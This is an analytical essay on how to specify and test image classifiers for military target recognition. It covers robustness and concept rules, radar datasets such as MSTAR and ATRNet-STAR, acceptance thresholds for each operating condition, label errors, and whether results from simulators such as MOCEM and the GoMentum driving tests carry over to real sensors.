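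To find the limits, the researchers recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that interrupts the brain's processing of the image, and chose between "car" and "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same image. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and lower contrast, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each, which made 80,000 judgements. They sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the level at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, t₁ was 0.84 and t₂ was 0.91.

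A version for tanks might require the classifier to recognise vehicles through frost as accurately as without it, up to a visual change of 0.84. But that limit was measured for cars in one collection of photographs. On another collection, with small and blurry images, the frost limit was 0.61. An army would have to repeat the experiment with its own cameras, and for radar it would need trained analysts instead of volunteers from the web. For each kind of change, 5,000 glances at altered images take only 1,000 seconds of viewing time.

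None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. ResNet50, a widely used network, correctly classified 99.53 per cent of the clean pictures and 99.08 per cent of those with added noise. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.61 percentage points, so to pass, ResNet50 would have had to score about one point higher on the noisy pictures than on the clean ones. It could not, because its score on the clean pictures was already less than half a point below 100 per cent. Its failure therefore reflects sampling uncertainty as well as the network's performance.

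Comparing the two requirements is more useful because it can reveal changes that a test of accuracy alone would miss. When the researchers compressed the images, one network ranked second of seven at keeping its accuracy but last at giving images the same labels as before. It was right about nearly as many images, but not the same ones.

A classifier can meet these requirements and still make many errors. In an example that Hu and colleagues use to explain correctness preservation, ResNet50 classifies a third of the pictures correctly before a change in brightness and a third afterwards, which satisfies the requirement. A classifier that labels everything "tank" satisfies both requirements. The measure of visual change also suits only alterations such as noise, blur and fading, so it doesn't cover a tree in front of the hull or an unfamiliar viewing angle. The limits also depend on the 200-millisecond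 viewing time. An analyst with a minute to study each picture would probably tolerate more frost, which would make the requirement stricter.

### Evidence of tracks and a turret

A third kind of partial specification concerns the grounds for a label. A *concept rule* requires a "tank" output to come with evidence of a tank's parts, for example:

f(x) = "tank" implies tracks(x) > tyres(x) and turret(x) > cargo bed(x).

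Here turret(x) is a score for how strongly the image suggests a turret. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) computes such scores with CLIP, a network trained on a very large number of pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of 512 numbers, and its training made the lists for a picture and its caption point in nearly the same direction. The score for "metallic" measures how closely the picture's list aligns with the average of the lists for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object".

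They tested rules of this kind on a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, including trucks, cats and frogs. One rule required more evidence of wheels than of ears for a "truck" output. The US Air Force, DARPA and the Army Research Laboratory partly funded the work, although it includes no military images.

The network under test first reduces each image to 512 numbers, then computes the label from them in a single linear step. The proof starts from these numbers rather than the pixels. Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear map from them to the numbers CLIP produces. Conditions on the label and the concept scores then become linear inequalities in the same 512 numbers, which a solver can check in seconds.

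But the precondition is still missing here, because nobody knows which lists of 512 numbers correspond to real pictures. Mangal and colleagues approximated the set with boxes that ran from the smallest to the largest values they had observed. The solver found violations in large boxes. The violations shrank in smaller boxes, and the boxes without any violations contained only one input each. They acknowledge that the rules hold only in small regions and compare their results to local robustness.

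They also state that a proof is only as reliable as how accurately CLIP recognises the concepts. On the test pictures, CLIP alone chose the right class 98.79 per cent of the time, compared with 96.73 per cent for the network under test. The method therefore still checks one classifier against a more accurate one, which is a milder form of the familiar circularity.

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) later used concept scores as an alarm during operation, comparing the scores for each new image with those typical of correct and incorrect outputs. Their check was right about 80 per cent of the time, both for ordinary mistakes and for images that an attacker had altered. If that rate applied equally to correct and incorrect labels, and the classifier labelled 967 of every 1,000 images correctly, the check would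 catch about 26 of the 33 mistakes but also reject about 193 correct labels. About seven in eight alarms would then be false. That might still be an acceptable trade-off if the weapon's only response to an alarm is not to fire.

Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, outline similar tools at NASA's Ames Research Center. If a network labels an image "truck", their tool would check whether the network also detected "metallic" and "rectangular". In their rover example, a concept counts as present when its similarity to the image exceeds 0.4. They concede that vision-language models still struggle with complex spatial relations. This matters for tanks, because the turret has to sit on the hull, not on the vehicle next to it. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes writing formal specifications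 over learned representations as an open challenge.

The example rule has the same gaps as any description of a tank by its parts. A classifier can satisfy it while labelling a self-propelled howitzer, a decoy or a wreck as a tank. Correctly labelling the Strv 103, a tank with no turret, violates it. A classifier that never outputs "tank" also satisfies the rule, because the rule applies only when that label appears. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so there is little reason to expect it to find a turret in the scattered bright points of a radar image.

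The three kinds of rule work better together. A classifier that labels everything "tank" passes the first two but fails the third when shown a bus. If every class has a concept rule, no classifier that always gives the same label can pass. Labelling a howitzer "tank" breaks none of the three rules, however, and the only way to find out how often a classifier makes that mistake is to test it on howitzers.

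### Ten vehicles and a radar

MSTAR, the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme, produced the best-known public data set for such tests. DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released it in the late 1990s, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) puts it at more than 8,000 target images. An aircraft with a synthetic aperture radar recorded ten types of vehicle:

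- two tanks, the T-62 and the T-72
- four armoured personnel carriers and scout cars, the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70
- a self-propelled howitzer, the 2S1
- an anti-aircraft gun, the ZSU-23-4
- a truck, the ZIL-131
- a bulldozer, the D7.

Each image shows one vehicle in 128 by 128 pixels, at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), the radar captured the vehicles from almost every degree of the full circle. The standard experiment trains the classifier on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) of 17 degrees and tests it on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. For an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the difference means flying about 1.4 kilometres farther away.

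*Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) explains that the test images also show the same vehicles, with the same serial numbers, as the training images. A classifier can therefore do well partly by memorising features of a particular T-72, such as its dents.

Testers call the circumstances of an image its *operating conditions* and sort them into three groups:

| Group | What can vary | Example for a T-72 |
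|---|---|---|
| Target | Version, equipment, moving parts, damage | Turret turned sideways, fuel drums removed |
| Sensor | Depression angle, viewing direction, resolution, noise | 45 degrees instead of 17 |
| Surroundings | Ground, vegetation, nearby objects | Edge of a wood instead of open grass |

Tests under *standard operating conditions* use images similar to the training images, while tests under *extended operating conditions* use images that differ more. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes the extended tests as involving large differences in depression angle, the position of moving parts or the version of the vehicle. A common extended test trains the classifier on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and tests it at 30 and 45 degrees. For an aircraft flying at 3,000 metres, the horizontal distance to the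 target is almost ten kilometres at 17 degrees and three at 45. Researchers have long known that images this different from the training images are harder to classify.

Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, gave an early tutorial on these conditions. They argued that a recogniser which compares new images with stored measurements works only in the situations that somebody has measured. MSTAR's own recogniser was to contain predictive models of the targets, which it could adjust to a new situation without retraining. It is a little ironic that researchers have since used the programme's images mostly to train networks on stored examples. (Networks that learn from simulated images alone have reached 75 per cent on the real ones, according to Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target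 Detection*.)

MSTAR varies the surroundings least. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, reports that recognition rates on MSTAR can stay high even when the target is absent from the image. The backgrounds are strongly correlated, presumably because each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground in both the training and the test images, so a classifier can identify the vehicle from the ground alone. The survey adds that researchers define their standard and extended tests differently, so many published scores cannot be compared.

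By 2025 many algorithms had stopped improving on MSTAR, and *SAR-GTR* (2025) describes it as no longer sufficient for validating new ones. That year China's National University of Defense Technology published a successor, for which *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) gives a total of 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types in five scenes. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) points out that this total counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems, and that 97,375 are distinct.

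The new data set offers two ways to divide the same images. One randomly assigns 70 per cent to training and 30 per cent to testing, so almost every test image closely resembles some of the training images. The other trains the classifier on two simple scenes and tests it on three cluttered ones. The second is a much better guide to how a weapon will perform in places its developers never visited.

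All 40 vehicles are civilian, including cars, buses and trucks, while MSTAR's are almost all military. To assess distinction, a reviewer needs both kinds in the same test. A classifier that knows only MSTAR's ten classes has to give a bus one of those ten labels, and the standard score doesn't reflect this mistake because the test contains no buses. *SAR-GTR* mentions an official experiment that adds the MSTAR vehicles to the new set. But the two collections come from different radars and places, so a network might separate military from civilian vehicles partly by recognising which collection an image belongs to.

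### A pass mark for each condition

With labelled test images, a developer can replace the missing definition by a pass mark, or *acceptance threshold*, for every operating condition:

for every condition c in C, A(c) ≥ θ(c).

C is the list of conditions, A(c) is the share of test images from condition c for which the classifier returns the recorded label, and θ(c) is the threshold. One line of such a requirement might be that the classifier recognises at least 95 per cent of T-72s at 30 degrees with the turret turned, and another that it labels at most one per cent of buses "tank" at the same angle. Nobody has to describe what a tank looks like, because an image counts as showing a tank if a tank stood in front of the sensor when somebody recorded it.

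Separate thresholds matter because an average can hide poor performance in one condition. A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time in nine conditions and 40 per cent in the tenth averages 93.1 per cent. If the tenth condition is snow, an army that looked only at the average would not discover the problem until it used the classifier in winter.

Measuring performance in each condition requires many images. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below one per cent, a tester needs about 299 independent images, all classified correctly. Twelve vehicle models at four depression angles, in three kinds of surroundings and three states of equipment, make 432 conditions, and testing each one to that standard takes about 129,000 images. That is more than the whole of ATRNet-STAR contains, even though the list of conditions is still short.

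Measured performance is also less informative when the test images are not independent. *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) lists 274 MSTAR test images of the D7 bulldozer. If these were independent, a perfect score on them would support an error rate below 1.1 per cent. But they show the same bulldozer from slightly different directions, so the score would be strong evidence about that machine but weak evidence about bulldozers in general.

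Unlike a proof, a passed threshold also allows a known rate of failure. A one per cent limit on buses allows one bus in a hundred to be misclassified. Statistics cannot settle whether that rate is acceptable, so somebody has to decide and sign for it. The figure also holds only while conditions resemble those of the test, and in a war they may soon change.

### What official and expert guidance asks for

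The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires realistic testing, including against an adversary who takes countermeasures. It does not set an accuracy figure for target recognition, so programmes have to supply their own thresholds.

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) contains a more detailed list of questions. It is an expert note, not official guidance, written for a commission on military AI that the Dutch government initiated. The British foreign ministry funded the series. Conn, Assaad and Tessier propose that developers keep a database for each weapon, with an entry for every autonomous capability that covers its risks from design to deployment.

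Their example is a system that recognises people by face, posture or behaviour. In testing, they would ask whether it can tell that a person is wounded, surrendering or otherwise out of action, assess the person's surroundings, and withstand disguise, camouflage and decoys. They also warn that coarse test data limits the test, while finer data takes more time and money.

These are good questions, and a tester could turn each into an operating condition by hiring actors. If the tester tells an actor to surrender, the tester gets an image and already knows its correct label. But Conn and colleagues attach no thresholds to the questions.

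### When the labels are wrong

One objection to relying on measured performance is that a classifier gets credit for sharing its labellers' mistakes. If a fraction e of the test labels is wrong, the measured accuracy can differ from the true accuracy by at most e. With 2 per cent of the labels wrong and a measured accuracy of 97 per cent, the true accuracy lies between 95 and 99 per cent. Such a test may be good enough for a threshold of 90 per cent, but it is useless for a threshold of 99 per cent, since even a perfect classifier would score only 98.

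Defenders of measured performance can reply that a label can record a fact about the scene rather than an opinion about the picture. In MSTAR the label records which vehicle stood on the ground, so nobody had to recognise it in the radar image. Mistakes tend to enter when people add categories afterwards. Two of the works above, *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* and *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images*, list the 2S1 as a rocket launcher, although it is a howitzer. This does not affect their experiments, because the class is simply "2S1". If someone had used their lists to sort the vehicles by type, every image of the 2S1 would have carried the wrong label, and a classifier could have learned the error perfectly.

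Where opinions are unavoidable, testers can at least measure how unreliable they are. Several people can label each image independently, and an inspector can check a random sample against better evidence, such as a site visit. This gives an estimate of e. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) presents a method for training classifiers on radar images when some of the labels are wrong.

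A bolder reply is that armies already rely on human analysts, so a classifier that matches the best of them is no worse than current practice. This is true of the average error rate but not of the pattern of errors. Two analysts working separately often make different mistakes, so one can correct the other, whereas a thousand weapons with the same network all make the same mistake whenever the same kind of object appears.

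The appeal to good records is the better reply, and it works on a test range. But footage from actual fighting, which is closest to a weapon's real use, is usually labelled by an analyst's judgement, often based on the same picture that the classifier receives.

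## Whether results from a simulator hold for real sensors

A simulator can supply as many labelled images as an army wants, including images of tanks in snow that nobody has photographed. But a proof or search in a simulator applies to images g(s) that a program has rendered, while a weapon receives images h(w) that a sensor records of a real situation w. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between a simulator's output and the output of the real sensor or system in the corresponding situation.

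Engineers study this gap for two purposes. To study *training transfer*, they train a network on simulated images and measure how well it recognises real ones. To study *test transfer*, they take a finished network, or a whole machine, and check whether it passes and fails the same tests in reality as in simulation.

Only test transfer bears directly on verification. A developer who trains a network on simulated tanks just needs it to learn something useful, and crude pictures may be enough for that. A reviewer who reads that a classifier passed in 10,000 simulated scenes needs to know how it would have done in the same scenes in reality. Success in training doesn't show that the simulator is accurate enough for this. For example, a network could learn from crude pictures that tanks have tracks, and do well on real photographs, even if the simulator draws snow so badly that any test in simulated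 snow is worthless.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) name two ways simulation results can mislead. *False confidence* arises when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a *false alarm* when it fails in simulation but passes in reality. False confidence in a weapon can kill people, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time and may lead an army to reject a good classifier.

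### A pedestrian who hesitates

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), the group behind Scenic and VerifAI, checked simulated results on a real track at GoMentum Station, a test site for driverless cars in Concord, California. They drove around part of the site with a laser scanner and cameras and turned the recordings into a digital copy of its streets, down to the cracks in the road.

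In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far they walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they paused (1 to 3 seconds). The car had to keep its centre more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre at all times. Its front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so this leaves little room.

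VerifAI ran 1,294 cases, of which 2 per cent, or about 26, broke the requirement. Fremont and colleagues chose seven for the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but lay close to failures, and two had passed comfortably. On the track, a Lincoln saloon running Apollo, an open-source driving program, met a dummy on a motor-driven platform. The researchers ran each case two to five times, which made 23 runs:

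| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

Of the runs that should have been unsafe, 62.5 per cent were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3 per cent of those that should have been safe were safe. There were few runs, so a wide range of true rates is compatible with these results. The exact 95 per cent binomial intervals are 24 to 91 per cent for the first figure and 68 to 99.8 per cent for the second.

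Even those intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the runs were independent, when the runs only repeat seven cases. Both cases that failed in simulation were unsafe at least once on the track, and so was one of the five that passed.

The simulation results did give some information about what would happen on the track. If the two had been unrelated, and the runs independent, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred experiments. This is good support for using a simulator to choose which tests to run on a track, as Fremont and colleagues intended.

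This evidence gives much weaker support for relying on a simulated pass. About 1,268 of the 1,294 cases passed in simulation. If one in 15 of those would be unsafe in reality, there would be about 85 unsafe cases among the passes and about 16 among the 26 failures. Most of the real failures would then be in scenes that had passed in simulation.

A rate of one unsafe run in 15 is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for being close to a failure, and the one unsafe run was among those ten. But the exact confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.2 to 32 per cent, or from 2 to 405 unsafe cases. The sample of failures is also selective, because the track tests left out another group of simulated failures, those with long delays before the pedestrian set off, which were hard to stage with the equipment.

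Results on the track were also unpredictable. In one case, the car's minimum distance from the dummy was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in the first track run. Five repeats of another case gave minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. The case that produced the collision also produced a run in which the car stayed more than six metres away. Part of this spread arose because the platform could not start by itself after a set delay, so somebody had to watch a countdown and trigger it by hand. When the same case can end in a collision or a wide miss, even a perfect simulator could only predict how often each happens, and four repeats are too few to check such a prediction.

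Fremont and colleagues replayed their recordings to find out why the car had failed in six runs. In four of them, Apollo wavered between giving way and overtaking the pedestrian. In one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, which ended in the collision, Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. Only this last failure was in perception, the part of the car that corresponds to a target classifier. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence about driving decisions and is of little use for judging a simulator's pictures.

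### When a guarantee would carry over

Differences in timing and position on the track could explain some of the disagreement. To remove these differences, Fremont and colleagues measured the settings that the track equipment had actually produced and reran the simulation with those settings, five times for each run. They had accurate position records for four runs.

They compared the car's real and simulated paths with the *Skorokhod metric*, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths. Two paths are at distance 1 if they differ only at one point, by a metre, or only by a constant delay of one second. They also used dynamic time warping to calculate an average deviation over the whole path.

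| Track run | Worst deviation, track against simulation | Worst deviation, simulations against each other | Average deviation, track against simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable pass, second run | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Run labelled "S3", which matches none of the seven cases | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 |
| Simulated failure, first run (the collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 |
| Same simulated failure, third run | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 |

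Some differences between the simulated and real runs had mundane causes. Apollo would not drive from the car's real starting position in the simulator, so the researchers had to move it slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a gentle slope badly. The simulations also differed from one another. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

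If every real run stays within a known Skorokhod distance of its simulated counterpart, a requirement that the simulated run meets by a large enough margin must also hold in reality. The margins at GoMentum were too small. The largest in the seven simulated cases was 3.45 metres, where the car stayed 5.95 metres from the pedestrian, while the smallest of the four deviations was above five. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation was not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone.

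The same reasoning applies to a proof about images. Suppose a verifier has shown that f(g(s)) is the right label for every s in S. To carry this over to the sensor, someone has to establish two more claims:

- For every real situation w described by some s in S, the image h(w) differs from g(s) by at most δ in any pixel value.
- For every s in S, f gives the same label to all images within δ of g(s).

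Together with the original theorem, these two claims imply that f correctly labels every real image of a situation in S. A verifier might prove the second claim, local robustness around every simulated image, for a small δ. A typical δ in the verification competition is 2/255 of the brightness range. The first claim then fails easily, because a renderer that puts a single leaf in the wrong place will usually get some pixel wrong by more than that. A δ large enough to allow for misplaced leaves would also allow a distant tank to be painted out, since the tank covers only a dozen pixels.

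A looser measure of similarity, such as one that ignores leaves and counts turrets, would avoid this problem. But defining it would require stating in pixels which differences matter for recognising a tank, which is close to the missing definition. For outdoor scenes, evidence that a simulator's results hold for real sensors therefore has to come from measurement.

### Finding the simulated scene in real footage

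At GoMentum, about eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half day for around 25 runs. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) propose searching existing recordings instead. If a detector misses cars in a certain kind of simulated scene, an engineer searches a collection of labelled real images for the same kind of scene and runs the detector on the matches. If it misses the cars there too, the simulated failure was genuine.

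Kim and colleagues use the scenario program itself to define "the same kind of scene" for the search. A real image matches if the program could have generated a scene with the same labelled objects in the same arrangement. The image may contain additional objects, and the algorithm compares only features that appear in both the program and the label.

Suppose a program puts the camera car on a road and another car four to ten metres ahead of it, outside any intersection. The algorithm reads the recorded positions from the label and uses a solver to check whether the camera car's position lies on a road. If so, it fixes that position and checks the car's heading, then the other car's position and heading, and finally the intersection condition. Checking one feature at a time keeps each problem small. When the label does not show which recorded car corresponds to which car in the program, the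 algorithm must try the possible pairings, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of objects.

Kim and colleagues tried it on 700 street images from Boston, each with at most four objects, and five traffic scenarios. Three people searched the same images by hand, and the researchers kept the images on which all three agreed:

| Scenario | Images found by all three people | Images found by the algorithm |
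|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing in an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against the traffic, another vehicle near | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every match that the people had found, plus 20 more images. Twelve of those were matches the people had missed. The other eight were mistakes caused by the labels, which placed a pedestrian in the intersection when the picture showed him on the pavement beside it.

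This experiment tests the search. The next step would be to compare a detector's accuracy on simulated images and matching real ones. The counts suggest that this would be difficult for rare scenes, where a failure search is most useful. The collection held enough images of common scenes to allow some measurement, but only two or none of each rare scene. A detector that recognises the cars in two real images may still fail on half of all such scenes. Kim and colleagues consider empty results useful, because developers can use them to decide which scenes to record.

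The labels also limit the method, because those in the Boston collection gave only the position, heading and type of each object. Tests with VerifAI had shown that a network failed to detect traffic cones in front of an orange vehicle, but a query for that scene would return cones in front of vehicles of any colour. The detector would probably find most of those cones, and an engineer might wrongly dismiss the failure as an artefact of the simulator. For a target classifier, the labels would have to include the engine temperature for infrared images and the turret's direction for radar, and few people filming a battle will have recorded either.

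### Repainting real scenes

Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, avoid the shortage of matching images by generating a synthetic image to match each real one. They start from a real street photograph in which people have labelled every pixel as road, car, person and so on. A generative network receives only these labels and produces a new picture with the same objects in the same places. They then test a single trained network on both images and compare its performance, so this is a study of test transfer.

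The network under test performs *segmentation*, assigning a class to every pixel. Its score for a class is the area where its answer and the correct answer overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. For both cars and people, the scores on the paired real and synthetic images had a correlation of about 0.7, which Rosenzweig and colleagues call surprisingly strong. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score on one image of a pair determines the score on the other.

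When each image's score was averaged over all classes, the correlation between synthetic and real scores fell to 0.40 on 500 hand-labelled images and 0.46 on a second set of 15,000 whose labels came from other networks. A straight-line prediction from the synthetic scores would therefore account for 16 and 21 per cent of the variation in real scores (the squares of the correlations), compared with about half for cars and people. An engineer could use synthetic scores to choose which kinds of scene to examine first, but not to decide whether the network passes on a particular scene.

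The network also made different mistakes on real and synthetic inputs. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a simple program to tell whether an input was real or synthetic from the network's output alone, using features such as the network's uncertainty along the edges of objects. The program did this easily, and did better still when it was given only the network's errors. Similar scores on a class therefore did not mean that the network was making the same errors for the same reasons. Errors matched best for large areas such as road and buildings, which matter least for a target classifier.

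These conditions are also favourable because the generator was trained on the same collection of street scenes as the network under test, so its images resembled the network's training data. When Rosenzweig and colleagues gave it label maps from a driving simulator, it rendered those streets in the same style. The method is meant to let an engineer invent a scene and still test the network on fairly realistic pictures. In one of these pictures, however, the generator had added a smudge shaped almost like a stop sign. If a generator added something like a gun barrel to a tractor, the classifier would mislabel the tractor solely because of an error in the simulator.

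### Radar networks that learned from simulated tanks

*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) presents and reviews radar experiments on military vehicles. These experiments concern training transfer, but they are relevant here because they show how much a published accuracy can depend on simulation details that no army could reproduce in war.

Many of the earlier results used SAMPLE, a public data set that pairs measured radar images, some of them from MSTAR, with simulated ones. SAMPLE's creators simulated the same vehicles that the radar had recorded, matching their details to notes and photographs from the measurements. They also shifted each measured image to line up the vehicle with its simulated counterpart. A weapon could not do this, because it would already have to know which vehicle it was looking at to choose the right simulated image.

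Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks on the simulated half of SAMPLE and tested them on the measured half. Their best single-network method was right 91 per cent of the time, and averaging several networks raised this to almost 95 per cent. Camus and colleagues repeated the experiment using only one computer model of each of MSTAR's ten vehicle types, which they took from the internet. They simulated the radar images with MOCEM, a program developed for the French defence ministry.

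The simulator's models differed from the real targets in several details. The model bulldozer's blade was raised, while the real one rested on the ground. The model of the ZIL-131 truck was 40 centimetres too long and had no front winch. The model anti-aircraft gun's turret pointed in a different direction from the real one, and the model had a metal log at the back where the real one was wooden. Such details matter more in radar than in photographs because a small change in shape can redirect a strong reflection.

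The table shows the accuracy of three training methods on measured images. *Adversarial training* alters each training image slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error. The method in the last row adds random noise to the images and to the network's internal features, and trains the network to give its answers slightly less than full confidence. For the third column, Camus and colleagues kept SAMPLE's simulated training images but undid the alignment of the measured ones and added other versions of two vehicles. The last column adds random shifts to the training images, so that the network learns not to depend on the vehicle's exact position.

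| Training method | SAMPLE as published | SAMPLE, unaligned and with other versions | Models from the internet | The same, with random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.8% | 33.6% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 39.7% | 27.2% | 54.5% |
| Noise and reduced certainty | 91.1% | 47.9% | 20.3% | 31.4% |

The method that scored best on SAMPLE was the worst of the three with the internet models, where it was right only twice as often as a random guess among ten classes. Undoing the alignment and adding a few vehicles cut its accuracy on SAMPLE itself almost in half. The early high scores were correct, but they apply to a situation in which the developer knows the enemy's vehicles down to the position of their turrets.

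Camus and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by varying the simulation. For each round of training, they randomly changed the radar's resolution, the strength of the ground reflections, the sensor noise and the vehicle's position, and deleted about half of the vehicle's brightest reflections. This *domain randomisation* is meant to make the simulated images varied enough that real ones fall within their range. Combined with random shifts of the images, it raised accuracy to 50.5 per cent. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy to 66.7 per cent, and using a larger network and averaging over several networks and shifted copies of each image raised it to 75.3 per cent.

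The average was 75 per cent, but the networks recognised 96 per cent of the images of the 2S1 howitzer and only 48 per cent of those of the BRDM-2, a scout car. Camus and colleagues kept several settings because they gave better results, and mention no separate set of measured images for making these choices, so the average may be slightly too high.

Their paper reports that all the training methods converged well, so the developers had no sign during training that a network would get four out of five real images wrong. A verifier that checked such a network on every image MOCEM could generate might have found very few errors. The resulting certificate would have been correct for MOCEM's images, but it would not have shown that the network could recognise tanks in real ones.

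This example of false confidence is extreme, because the network had learned from the same simulator that would have tested it. It could rely on quirks of MOCEM's images that real images lack. A classifier trained on measured images would not have learned those quirks, and might instead fail on simulated images and pass on real ones. Good transfer from simulated training images to real ones is a mildly encouraging sign for a simulator, since its images must contain some of the features that identify real vehicles, but it does not predict which of the simulator's test results are right.

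### One T-72 and another

Some of the drop comes from testing on individual vehicles that were not in the training data, rather than from simulation. Networks trained directly on MSTAR's measured images usually reach about 95 per cent accuracy, but their test images show the same individual vehicles as their training images. Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured images of only one of the three T-72s in the data and tested it on all three. On average across the choices of training vehicle, the network recognised the T-72 it was trained on in 93.4 per cent of images and the other two in 71.6 per cent. For the BMP-2, an armoured carrier, the corresponding figures were 80.5 and 67.7 per cent.

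Their networks trained only on simulated images did slightly better than that on the same two types, with 77.2 per cent for the T-72 and 80.2 per cent for the BMP-2. The comparison is a little unfair, since the simulated method included randomisation and the measured one did not, and Camus and colleagues warn that two types are few. Even so, a network going from one real T-72 to another with different equipment and side skirts lost about as much accuracy as one going from a simulated T-72 to real ones.

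Real vehicles of the same type differ, so there is no single gap between a simulator and reality. Tests in a simulator that reproduces one T-72 perfectly could still give the wrong result for another. In a specification, "T-72" in the scene parameters therefore has to cover a range of equipment, damage and turret positions, and an experiment on whether simulator results hold for real sensors has to include several real vehicles of each type.

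### Simulators built from recordings

Since 2020, many researchers have tried to narrow the gap between simulation and reality by building simulators from real data. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies of this gap in driving tests, from 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 179 try to reduce it. Twelve rebuild scenes from driving or sensor logs, six use neural rendering (which includes Gaussian splats), and 14 use diffusion models to generate or refine pictures, video or traffic.

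Images from such simulators look more like the sensor's own, which should help with a classifier that processes one image at a time. But if the system under test steers away from the recorded path, the simulator has to generate views that the camera never captured. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a good match with the recording is no evidence about these generated views. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has announced a learned model that generates data for several sensors under the user's control. The review suggests checking how such models handle new viewpoints and whether their output is consistent over time and between sensors.

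The same applies to a tank reconstructed from drone footage. The simulator will reproduce it well from the drone's height and distance, but can only extrapolate how it looks from a ditch. Learned methods have a further problem with objects absent from their training data. Camus and colleagues mention earlier work that used a generative network to make simulated radar images look like measured ones. Classifiers trained on the resulting images were almost 95 per cent accurate. However, the network had to be trained on measured images and could not improve images of new kinds of vehicle, so it would have helped least with an enemy's newest tank.

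More realistic images do not automatically make a simulator's verdicts more reliable. According to the review, a difference in the image may change the system's behaviour, which may in turn change the verdict. A better image may leave the behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail when the car is close to its braking limit. To show that a simulator's verdicts are sound, researchers have to trace the effects of such differences through the system's behaviour to the verdict.

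Most studies measure an earlier link in the chain. The largest group, 107 of the 235, compares sensor data or perception results. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight report pass/fail rates or how often a human driver had to take over. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their records how many studies trace the whole chain, so these counts are only a rough guide. The review is a preprint and excludes unpublished industrial work, which may include some of the best comparisons.

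Another option is to run two simulators and trust a verdict only when they agree. The review cites work that combines the predictions of several driving simulators, with the caution that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with reality. If two radar simulators load the same computer model of a T-72, and that model has the fuel drums in the wrong place, both will repeat the error. Their agreement would be better evidence if different people had built the models from different sources.

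### An experiment for a target classifier

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for data sets that pair simulated runs with physical ones and include all four combinations of passing and failing. For a target classifier, such an experiment would begin with a network whose weights are fixed and a simulator that needs no further adjustment. If the developers had tuned the simulator on images from the same test range, the comparison would overstate how well it matches real sensors.

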